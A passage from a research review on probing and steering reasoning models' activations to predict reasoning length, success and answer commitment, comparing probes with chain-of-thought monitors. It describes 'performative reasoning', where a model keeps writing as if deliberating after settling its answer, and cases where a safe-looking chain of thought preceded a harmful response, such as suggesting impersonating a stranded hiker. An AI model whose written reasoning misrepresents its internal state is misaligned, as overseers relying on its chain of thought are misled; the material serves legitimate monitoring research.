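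Esakkiraja and colleagues found that a model reasoned for longer when they steered it against its early tool decisions. A conflict created before the reasoning began could explain this, but they kept steering while the model wrote, so the continued steering could also be the cause. Yang and colleagues tried a shorter intervention, which pushed the activations away from the first document and towards an even weighting of all of them. When they applied it only at the first step of generation, it raised the accuracy of the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B from 35.7% to 46.8% on contradictions that required inference, but lowered it from 63.2% to 59.8% on contradictions about dates. So a change at the first step can affect the final answer, although they didn't examine how it affected the reasoning in between.

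In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning itself, but measured confidence instead of conflict. Whenever one of three 32-billion-parameter models proposed an answer partway through its reasoning, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They calculated a difference-of-means direction from low to high ratings. Adding this direction from the middle of a chain onwards shortened the response by about 1,300 tokens on average, and subtracting it lengthened the response by about 2,500. Adding it from the start of generation also shortened the reasoning, with similar accuracy.

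The direction came from states in the middle of the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the pre-reasoning state already contains a useful level of confidence. Low confidence can also occur without a competing answer. In 84% to 89% of the chains, the model proposed only one answer and repeated it about five to nine times on average. A competing first guess that the model never wrote down could still have contributed to this rechecking, as Dang and colleagues argue happens in letter counting.

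The missing test looks feasible because Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define their conflict score for each token before averaging it. One could calculate the score at the last prompt token of a reasoning model and sample many chains of thought from the same prompt. Their prompts already include a useful control, which attributes the same false claim to either Encyclopedia Britannica or an anonymous Reddit post. If only the source changes, a difference in the reasoning would be hard to attribute to the question's difficulty. The test would still need a text-only classifier for comparison, since the source's name might predict the reasoning just as well.

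## Predicting the length and success of the reasoning

A probe on a model's pre-reasoning state can predict fairly well how long the model will reason. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* for QwQ-32B and for four Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They argue that the models plan the length of their reasoning before they start writing it. It is still unknown whether conflict in the pre-reasoning state predicts that length.

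### From a hard question to a long chain

Their probe reads the activation h at the last token of the prompt and predicts a number instead of a class:

predicted number of reasoning tokens = w · h + b

They fitted w and b with Lasso regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, so most weights shrink to zero. The questions came from MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, and a tenth of them served as the test set. The correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 across the models. In the main example it was 0.84, so the prediction accounted for about 70% of the variation in length.

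The activations can predict the length of the reasoning well even if the model hasn't planned that length. They might encode only that a question is hard, and the model might then write until it is done. Similarly, a person can look at a page of sums and tell which ones will take the most lines to work out, although nobody has decided on the number of lines.

The wording of the question probably helps predict the length too. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted how hard school students had found 4,000 maths problems. A probe on the activations before generation reached a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, and a simple model based on word frequencies reached 0.72 to 0.74. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* estimates how much reasoning a question needs, either from hidden states or from the question's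 text alone. Sheng and colleagues don't compare their probe with a text-only predictor.

To find out how the models encode the length, they averaged the activations for each level of difficulty and subtracted the average for the easiest level:

rᵢ = μ(level i) − μ(level 1), for i = 2 to 5

The four resulting vectors point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99 at the layer where they agree best. Some of this agreement is automatic because all four subtract the same average. The cosines would be 0.5 even if the five averages were all equally far from each other. But 0.99 is far higher, so harder questions seem to move the activations along a single direction. The vectors also get longer with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the models write.

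### Lengthening and shortening the reasoning

Sheng and colleagues then averaged the four vectors into one, r, and steered by adding αr to the activations. The table shows the number of reasoning tokens on GPQA Diamond, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | α = −0.2 | α = −0.05 | No steering | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 (5.7%) | 6,244 (28.1%) | 6,998 (33.9%) | 7,876 (40.2%) | 8,380 (40.3%) |
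| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 (15.4%) | 6,035 (44.3%) | 6,366 (50.8%) | 5,927 (51.6%) | 5,137 (50.2%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 (17.4%) | 4,696 (44.7%) | 5,881 (55.8%) | 6,810 (59.8%) | 7,274 (54.3%) |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 (48.4%) | 7,473 (59.8%) | 8,088 (60.6%) | 8,763 (60.2%) | 9,863 (55.9%) |

Subtracting the vector shortened the reasoning in every model, and adding it lengthened the reasoning in all but the 14-billion-parameter one. The strongest subtraction also lowered three models' accuracy to well below 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer.

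Milder subtraction did no harm on easy questions. When asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to − 100, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B normally pairs the terms, gets −50, and then confirms it by other methods, using 2,253 tokens in all. With the vector subtracted, it stopped after pairing the terms. Adding the vector at moderate strengths raised accuracy on the harder AIME 2024 problems by 1.25 to 5.83 percentage points. With eight rollouts on each of 30 problems, the largest gain is only 14 more correct answers out of 240.

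Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Subtracting the vector raised the logit of the tag that closes the thinking section, and adding the vector lowered it, with much smaller effects on random tokens. The vector might work entirely through this logit, so Sheng and colleagues changed the logit directly. Multiplying it by 0.8 left all five models with almost no correct answers. Doubling it hardly affected four of them, but the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning shrank from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, its answer grew from 386 tokens to 5,795, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92.2% to 56.2%. They conclude that the planning causes the change in the logit, not the other way around.

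That experiment shows that a fixed multiplier is a poor substitute for the vector. The vector could still work mainly through the closing tag, because steering can change the tag's logit by a different amount at each step. Sheng and colleagues also point to changes in the logits of words such as "Alright" and "Wait", but nearly all of these were tiny. The largest was a drop of 0.2 for "Alright" when they subtracted the vector. Adding the vector raised none of the listed words' logits by more than about 0.01.

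As in the studies of early answers, the researchers calculated the vector from the pre-reasoning state but applied it at every layer and every token. A model might set the length of its reasoning at the start, or it might keep reassessing the difficulty as it goes. Steering this way would affect the length in either case.

### Separating complexity from deliberation

Because r comes from comparing hard questions with easy ones, it reflects both how complex the question is and how much the model is going to deliberate. *Separable Representations of Task Complexity and Deliberation in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tries to separate the two. In the activations before the reasoning, complexity formed a U-shaped curve ordered from simple tasks to complex ones, and a nonlinear probe could classify it above chance. The paper derives a separate direction for deliberation by contrasting prompts,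 then removes the parts that reflect style or obedience to instructions. A geometric test found no evidence that the cleaned direction overlaps with the complexity curve.

Steering against this direction cut reasoning tokens by up to 22% on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, and accuracy changed by no more than about 1% in most settings. In the table above, cutting tokens by about 20% came with an accuracy drop of 11 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (at α = −0.05) and 12 points for QwQ-32B (at α = −0.2). The models and methods differ, but one would expect this gap if r also lowers the model's estimate of a hard question's difficulty, while the cleaned direction only reduces how much it deliberates.

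If complexity and deliberation can change independently, a long chain of thought doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents the question as hard, and a developer could shorten the reasoning without changing the model's estimate of difficulty. The evidence for this independence is still incomplete, because the steering targeted deliberation, not complexity. Two directions can also be geometrically separate and still feed into the same later computation. Comparing a complexity probe's readings before and after the steering would help test whether the two are independent.

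### Predicting success

A model's chance of success is harder to read from its activations than the difficulty of the question. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on the activations at the last prompt token to predict whether a chain of thought would reach the right answer. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older language model, to make the same prediction from the text. Each test set had 1,000 problems, half of them solved, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

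| Model and problems | Probe | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, algebra (AQuA) | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese school exams | 69.1% | 66.2% |
| Mistral-7B, algebra (AQuA) | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-7B, olympiad | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B, Chinese school exams | 67.1% | 65.5% |

The probe scored higher in all six comparisons, but three of its leads were 3 points or less, which could be chance on test sets of this size. Most of what it could predict was therefore available from the text. For Llama, the probe did no better on the finished chain than on the prompt for olympiad problems, at 75.9%, but its accuracy on algebra rose from 60.0% with the prompt to 69.4% with the finished chain. Neither model is a reasoning model, and their chains averaged only 255 to 402 tokens.

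*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a single direction in a model's activations predicts success on any kind of question. The direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on trivia questions it answered correctly and on those it got wrong. Across six models, its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.88 for naming the country a city is in and 0.78 to 0.86 for simple sums, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. When models replied "I don't know", their activations lay at the low end of the direction, so the direction may represent confidence.

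Directions trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well there, so only the transfer from trivia failed. The result doesn't show that models can't foresee their success at mathematics, though it is sometimes read that way. The models also solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, and the one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had no prompt to reason. Their success at short answers is weak evidence of whether a long chain of thought would succeed.

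The best evidence on how the reasoning setting affects predictions of success comes from GPT-OSS-20B, which has low, medium and high settings. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted before generation whether the majority of five answers would be correct. From the low setting to the high one, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A longer chain gives the model more chances to fix an unpromising start, and the pre-reasoning state doesn't include what happens in the chain. But a nonlinear probe still reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the signal the linear probe missed was still present.

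### After the first few tokens

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) found that prediction did not improve as the reasoning continued. The study gave 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems to Qwen3-8B and trained probes after 4, 8, 16 and up to 512 reasoning tokens. The AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens, stayed around 0.8 for about the first hundred, and then declined.

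David attributes the decline to a selection effect. A probe at token 256 can only be tested on chains at least 256 tokens long, and by then the model has finished most of the easy problems. In the invented example below, the model solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones throughout, and the probe detects only whether a problem is easy or hard.

| Tokens written | Easy chains still running (correct) | Hard chains still running (correct) | Probe's AUROC |
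|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 (90) | 100 (30) | 0.81 |
| 128 | 50 (45) | 90 (27) | 0.78 |
| 256 | 10 (9) | 80 (24) | 0.63 |

The probe is equally good at every position, but its AUROC falls because fewer easy problems remain to distinguish from the hard ones. In David's data, the probe's accuracy within each group stayed nearly constant, which supports this explanation.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the early score of 0.84. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so predicting success from the group alone would give an AUROC of 0.77. Within the groups, the probe scored 0.77 and 0.72 after four tokens. David also stopped every chain at 512 tokens, when 566 of the 1,500 were unfinished. Only about 620 answers were wrong in total. If most of the unfinished chains counted as wrong, the probe was largely predicting which chains would exceed the limit.

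Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested whether such a probe detects anything about the particular attempt. When a test set contains several attempts at each problem,

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

where λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. David had one chain per problem, so λ was 0 and the score could only measure how well the probe ranked problems. Bulut used a public collection with 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 problems. After four tokens, a probe like David's reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to compare, it scored 0.496, which is no better than guessing.

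So four tokens into the chain, this probe's predictions still relied on information about the problem. Its pooled score fell to about 0.55 by token 32, before any chain had finished, so the selection effect can't explain that decline. Bulut suggests that information about the problem fades from the latest token's activations as the model writes. A probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem scored 0.52 to 0.56 from about token 32, slightly better than chance.

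### Chains that never finish

Some chains of thought fail because they reach the token limit before they finish. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation*, gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 200 AIME problems and a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished its reasoning on 56.5% of the problems and got 96.5% of those right. On the rest, it was still reasoning at the limit, and its accuracy was 11.5%. Predicting at the start which chains would reach the limit could have saved a great deal of computation.

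Their probe was only weakly predictive. The best of 28 layers had an AUROC of 0.608, with a standard deviation of 0.080 across the five test folds, and this was measured 150 tokens into the reasoning rather than before it. Averaged over nine positions between tokens 50 and 300, probes on the activations beat a classifier based on repetition and next-token uncertainty by 0.035 (p = 0.063).

AIME problems get harder towards the end of each exam, and a problem's number was a better predictor than the probe of whether a chain would finish. In the first run, 41 of the 87 unfinished chains were on the last five problems of an exam, against 18 of the 113 finished ones. Knowing only whether a problem is among the last five gives an AUROC of 0.66. When Oladri and colleagues repeated the run for the probe, with the same problems and no random sampling, the share of finished chains rose to 62%, so the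 outcome changed on at least 11 problems. Because the probe had only 200 examples and the labels were unstable, its weak score doesn't show that the activations lack the information.

### Difficulty, low confidence and conflict

A prediction of long reasoning could be based on the difficulty of the question, low confidence, or a conflict between answers. These usually occur together, since a hard problem takes more steps, leaves the model less sure of its answer, and has more plausible wrong answers. Suppose easy questions take 1,000 tokens and produce a conflict 20% of the time, while hard ones take 5,000 tokens and produce a conflict 60% of the time. With equal numbers of each, questions with a conflict would average 4,000 tokens and the others about 2,300, even though conflict does not itself lengthen the reasoning.

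The number of steps a question requires, the model's confidence in its answer, and the presence of a competing answer don't always go together. A long multiplication takes many steps, but a model may be confident of getting it right and have no competing answer. Recalling the birth year of an obscure painter takes no steps, but the model may have little confidence in any year. Counting the letters in "strawberry" takes few steps, but the count can contradict a confident first guess.

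Steering doesn't show which of the three is responsible. Hard and easy questions differ in all of them, so the direction Sheng and colleagues used may contain some of each. Cheng and colleagues could also change the length by steering along a direction for confidence. There is some evidence that confidence isn't the whole explanation, since Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the length of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning followed how difficult humans find the problems, even on problems the model solved reliably.

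Where the extra text appears is more informative than how much there is. In letter counting, Dang and colleagues found nearly all of it after the first answer. That fits doubt or a competing guess better than extra calculation steps, which would add text before the answer. A probe trained on total length combines the text before and after the first answer, so even a correlation of 0.84 doesn't show whether the internal state predicts a long calculation or repeated checks of a short one.

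## How the internal answer and the written reasoning change along the way

Researchers can't tell a long calculation from repeated checks of a short one without knowing when the model arrived at its answer. The activations and the text can suggest different times. A model may encode an answer hundreds of tokens before it writes one, or it may write an answer and then keep writing doubts about it.

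### Three ways to follow an answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of finding out, partway through a chain of thought, which option a model favours on a multiple-choice question:

- A probe reads the activations up to that point and gives a probability for each option. It learns from the answers that the model eventually gave, whether or not they were correct.
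- Forced answering stops the chain, tells the model to answer immediately, and reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D.
- A CoT monitor, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the question and the text so far. It names the option that the model has settled on, or replies "N/A" if the text doesn't yet indicate one.

These methods measure different things. Suppose a model is halfway through adding up a bill that comes to 18. If forced to answer, it might give the running total, 12. A probe might already predict 18, because it learns to predict the final answer. It therefore estimates pₖ, the probability of each final answer after k tokens. The monitor would output "N/A" until the model wrote a conclusion.

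A linear probe on a single token hardly worked. According to Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by the company behind the study, such probes predicted the final answer on MMLU at most 32% of the time, when guessing gives 25%. The researchers instead used an attention probe, which takes a weighted average of the activations at all the tokens so far:

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₜhₜ

The probe learns how much weight to give each token, with the weights adding up to 1. Its accuracy averaged 88% over the whole chain. The single-token probes failed, but this is consistent with other studies in which probes at the last prompt token were accurate. The probes in those studies read one fixed position, while the single-token probes had to work at any point in a chain, including the middle of a sentence about something else.

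An activation can also encode an answer because the model is about to write it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates this signal from one for the final answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), researchers removed the direction for the answer's token from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 while it worked on logic puzzles with made-up words. In one case, the model still wrote well-formed sentences but shortened "impus" to "impu". The direction apparently carried the spelling of the answer rather than the decision to give it. The late jump that Mendi and Bent found in decisions to speak could partly be this kind of signal.

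### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained the probes on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU whose questions mostly require recall. They tested the probes on 528 other MMLU-Redux questions and on 157 questions from GPQA-Diamond, which usually require several steps of reasoning.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the chain, and the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began with low accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call it performative reasoning when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. Goodfire adds that the term describes a mismatch and doesn't imply deception.

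In one example of performative reasoning, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% as soon as the prompt ended. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

To compare datasets, the researchers measured how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the chain:

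performativity = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

In an invented example, the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over the chain, and the monitor's rises from 0.40 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.55, so performativity, the difference between them, is 0.45. If both accuracies had risen from 0.30 to 0.85, performativity would be 0. The measured values follow, and the last column uses forced answers instead of the probe.

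| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's performativity differs very clearly between easy and hard questions. For GPT-OSS, performativity on the hard questions was still more than half its level on the easy ones, so the paper's description of GPQA-Diamond as "genuine reasoning" fits R1 better.

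Some gap between probe and monitor is unavoidable, because a model can't state its conclusion before it has written anything. The monitor's instructions widen the gap by offering an "N/A" option, which discourages the monitor from solving the question itself. R1 gets most MMLU questions right, so a monitor that worked out the correct answer could often predict R1's answer before the reasoning began. The gap therefore shows that the answer wasn't yet evident from the text, but not that the activations held information a well-informed reader couldn't have guessed.

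Model size mattered much as difficulty did. On MMLU, the probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain, while the probe for the full R1 was accurate almost immediately. A small model may need to reason through a question that a large model can answer from memory.

### Stopping once the answer is readable

If the answer is readable early, a developer can stop the chain and use the probe's prediction. Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The savings depend on how confident the probe has to be. At a threshold of 95%, according to Goodfire, stopping early had these effects:

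| Effect of stopping early | R1, easy questions (MMLU) | GPT-OSS, easy questions (MMLU) | R1, hard questions (GPQA-Diamond) | GPT-OSS, hard questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved | 67.7% | 61.3% | 33.4% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy, as a share of the original | 96.7% | 94.9% | 100.8% | 98.2% |

A small relative loss in accuracy can mean many more errors. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right, keeping 96.7% of that accuracy leaves it at 87%, so its errors rise from 10 in 100 to 13. Some of the text that seemed unnecessary was evidently preventing mistakes.

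Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. They measured the answer probabilities at the end of each reasoning step. A model usually moved from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer suddenly, often in a single step. The steps after this boundary didn't change the probability of the final answer, and stopping there shortened chains by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

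### Answers that never change, and answers that do

Datta and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the answer never changed. Averaged over all four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries, a figure lowered by its very stable tool choices. It wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

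Many of the changes were brief. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the forced answer left its previous value and returned within a few sentences about three times per chain. To filter out such flips, the researchers accept a new answer only after it has appeared k times in a row. For example, suppose the forced answers after successive sentences are

C, C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D, D

The raw sequence has three changes. With k = 3, the filter removes the single B and leaves only the change from C to D, which it detects at the third D. The filter uses only past answers, so it could run while the model writes.

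A model that has favoured D for ten sentences may still switch to A, so nobody can tell at the time whether a change is the last one. Saving all 760 tokens would require knowing that in advance. The stopping rules that Datta and colleagues tried saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by 2%.

Reasoning can improve a model's accuracy only on questions where the forced answer differs before and after it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them its answer never changes, and 45 of those answers are right. On the other 50, it is right 15 times when it answers directly and 35 times after reasoning. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, and the whole gain comes from the questions where the answer changed. Predictions based on the model's state before reasoning are also most likely to fail on those questions.

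Most of the useful changes seem to happen before the model first states an answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first candidate answer in a chain with the final one and averaged the results over eight models. Depending on the dataset, the text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, it corrected only five failed answers, each time by fixing the formatting.

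### Whether changes of course are genuine

Boppana and colleagues found evidence that a model's use of phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" depends on its internal state, although findings like these might suggest that it is only a stylistic habit learned in training. They had the monitor mark three kinds of inflection point in R1's chains on MMLU: reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking. They then separated out the 215 of 522 responses in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout.

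| Inflection points per 100 steps | Confident throughout | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Realisation | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Inflection points were more than twice as frequent per step when the probe was less confident. If R1 produced them only out of habit, the rate should have been about the same whether the probe's confidence was high or low. So when R1 writes that it is reconsidering, that is some evidence that its internal answer is unsettled.

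The table doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. If the chains in both groups had the same number of steps, about a quarter of all inflection points would come from responses in which the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. The other group also includes responses in which the probe's confidence started at, say, 85% and rose without a large shift.

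Sometimes the text and the probe change together. R1 was asked what Python 3 prints for a certain command. Its text first favoured option B, which would have been right in Python 2, and the probe's reading for B rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions treat the command differently, and both the text and the probe switched to C.

This coincidence wasn't reliable across responses. A shift here means a change of 20 percentage points in the leading option's probability between two steps, and the test was whether an inflection point followed within ten steps. For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as otherwise on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the inflection points tended to come before the shifts, which could mean that writing the doubt down helped change the answer. The results also depended a good deal on the ten-step window and the 20-point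 threshold. The probe can therefore identify responses that contain more doubt, but not the sentence in which the model changes its mind.

A model can also reconsider its answer without changing it. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, about 87% of rollouts contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed about six times on average (the average across all rollouts was about eight proposals). This repetition fits Boppana and colleagues' finding if backtracking usually signals doubt about an answer rather than a change to a different one.

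### What precedes "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for the activations that make a model write "wait". They studied R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model with a sparse crosscoder, a network that breaks down the activations of both models into combinations of shared features. Theirs had 32,768 features. For each feature j, they estimated its contribution at the token just before "wait":

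mⱼ = P(wait) − P(wait, with feature j set to zero)

If the probability of "wait" is 0.30 and removing a feature lowers it to 0.22, that feature contributes 0.08. Testing every feature separately would take more than 32,000 forward passes per example, so the researchers approximated the contributions using gradients. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

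The features that made "wait" more likely were mostly active when the model was backtracking or checking its work. Strengthening them often made the model write "wait" over and over, so they may promote the word more than the behaviour. The features that made "wait" less likely had more varied effects. In a problem about three primes that add up to 100, strengthening such features made the model go back to its first approach, express uncertainty or recall an irrelevant fact. Strengthening one feature made the model conclude, while reversing it made the model try again.

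Those continuations all came from one problem. In a larger test on 100 problems from MATH-500, the researchers strengthened four features, one at a time, for the first 100 tokens of the steered text. Each feature lengthened the chains, by a median of 21% to 45%. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 84% for three features, close to the original 81%, but fell to 61% for the fourth. The features therefore affect how the reasoning continues. But the researchers chose them by their effect just before "wait", so the results don't show whether the features were already active at the end of the prompt.

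Cheng and colleagues examined a similar moment, the end of a sentence in which the model proposes an answer and could plausibly stop. After proposals that turned out not to be the last, the next word was a backtracking word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm" at least half the time. After the last proposal, this happened in about 2% of cases or fewer. They then added or subtracted the confidence direction at a single token, the last one of the proposal. The probability of a backtracking word changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

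| Model | Confidence added | Confidence subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −22 | +36 |
| Qwen3-32B | −22 | +42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −34 | +40 |

The effect is more surprising because the direction came from the model's ratings of its own confidence rather than from examples of backtracking. For comparison, the researchers calculated a commitment direction from the difference between final and earlier proposals. It controlled backtracking about as well as the confidence direction did but had much less effect on the confidence ratings. The two directions were nearly perpendicular (average cosine 0.028). The commitment direction may act mainly on the next word, while the confidence direction seems to influence an assessment that affects both how the model rates an answer and whether the model checks it.

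Adding a sentence that confidently restated the proposal led the models to end their reasoning soon afterwards more often than single-token steering did, though steering was better at preventing an immediate "wait". So a model's written expression of confidence reflects its internal state and also influences what the model does next.

Adding confidence too early lowers accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues steered models toward confidence from the first generated token, chains became 8% to 20% shorter and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. When they waited 5,000 tokens before steering, chains shortened by less, but two of the models lost less accuracy and the third became slightly more accurate than without steering. They suggest that a model made overconfident at the start skips checks on steps that later reasoning depends on.

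They also point out that steering shows what the direction can do, not how much a model normally relies on it. The natural strength of the direction at a proposal correlated with whether the model stopped there in Olmo (0.49) and Qwen (0.64), but not in the distilled model. Models also sometimes stop without being confident, after noting how long they have spent on the problem.

### One reading or the whole trajectory

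Because of these changes, a series of readings might predict behaviour better than a single one. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The behaviours to be predicted were harmful final responses and wrong answers to maths problems.

Their probe passes each token's activation through a small network φ and keeps the highest value so far in every coordinate:

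uₜ = max(φ(h₁), φ(h₂), …, φ(hₜ))

If three tokens give (0.2, 0.7), (0.5, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.9), the result after the third is (0.5, 0.9), the largest value in each position. The probe converts this vector into a probability at every token of the prompt and the chain of thought, and this series of probabilities is the probe's trajectory. A second classifier receives 55 summary features of the trajectory, such as its average, slope, largest fall and the jump where the reasoning begins. For comparison, the static probe uses only the last value, at the end of the reasoning.

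The researchers trained probes on four collections of harmful and harmless text and tested each on all four, which gave 112 combinations of model, training set and test set.

| AUROC of the static probe | Combinations | Average gain from the trajectory | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 34 | +0.217 | 34 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 29 | +0.068 | 27 |
| 0.80 or above | 49 | 0.000 | 28 |

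Using the trajectory greatly improved predictions where the single reading did poorly, but brought no average improvement where it did well. Part of the gain probably comes from different training labels rather than from change over time. The static probe learned from labels on existing text, while the trajectory classifier learned from what the models went on to write. On one test set, Gemma-4-12B's static probe had an AUROC of 0.307, which is worse than guessing. The trajectory classifier reached 0.802, but reversing the static probe's scores alone would have given 0.693. A fairer comparison would train a classifier on the same labels as the trajectory classifier, with the last reading as its only input.

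Chrabąszcz and colleagues don't report how well the prompt's part of the trajectory alone predicts the outcome. In the closest comparison, the classifier receives the prompt and only the beginning of the chain. The table shows its AUROC, averaged over the seven models.

| Part of the chain included | Harmful response | Wrong maths answer |
|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 0.906 | 0.857 |
| First 50% | 0.931 | 0.830 |
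| All | 0.944 | 0.842 |
| First 50 tokens | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| First 500 tokens | 0.938 | 0.809 |
| First 4,000 tokens | 0.944 | 0.831 |

For harmful responses, most of the signal is present in the first 5% of the chain, which is about 30 tokens at the median length of 592. The rest of the chain raised the score by only 0.038. This agrees with Ri and colleagues' finding that most switches in reasoning about refusals happen when the outcome is already fixed. But 30 tokens are enough for an opening sentence, which in some models can decide whether they refuse, so the score at 5% may be higher than the prompt alone would allow.

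In maths, the classifier did considerably better with the first 5% of the chain than with the first 50 tokens, which is odd because the median chain had 799 tokens, and 5% of that is only 40. The researchers' explanation is that the signal lies in the long chains, where 5% is more than 50 tokens. Another possibility is that the cut reveals the chain's length, because the 5% point depends on where the chain ends. This may help the classifier because wrong answers often follow long chains. The researchers removed the token count from the features, but other features, such as the slope per token, can still vary with it. The fixed token limits are a more reliable guide to what a monitor could predict while the model is writing, and with those the maths predictions kept improving up to 4,000 tokens.

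The trajectory's advantage in maths also didn't carry over well to a different dataset. When the researchers trained the classifier on GSM8K and tested it on MATH, or the reverse, it didn't beat the static probe for any of the five Qwen and Llama models. The level at which the trajectory settled mattered most in the harm task, while how much it fluctuated mattered most in maths.

Readings at a single token were much less reliable than those that combined many. The single-token probe's score moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, and its average AUROC for harmful responses was 0.720, against 0.925 for the version that kept the maximum score. To deal with this, Li and colleagues averaged the activations over each reasoning step before comparing them with a safety direction. This instability might also contribute to the dip in the tool-call probes, and to the hinted option fading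 mid-chain and returning at the end.

A trajectory would be most useful when the chain of thought is misleading. In 3% to 12% of the samples, the chain of thought looked safe but the response was harmful. For example, one model planned to suggest only harmless prank calls, then proposed pretending to be a stranded hiker in need of help. When both classifiers were set to wrongly flag 5% of safe responses, the static probe caught 38.4% of 508 such cases and the trajectory classifier caught 42.1%. This difference could be due to chance.

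## What a successful prediction does and does not show

A probe on the pre-reasoning state gives every rollout of a prompt the same score, so it can predict only the odds of an outcome. This limits how accurate any such probe can be, and a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the limit. Readings taken during the chain of thought can predict the outcome better, partly because the chain by then contains words that the model sampled at random.

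### The limit set by sampling

Let Y be 1 if a rollout has the outcome (a refusal, for example) and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability of that outcome for a given prompt. The law of total variance splits the variation in Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

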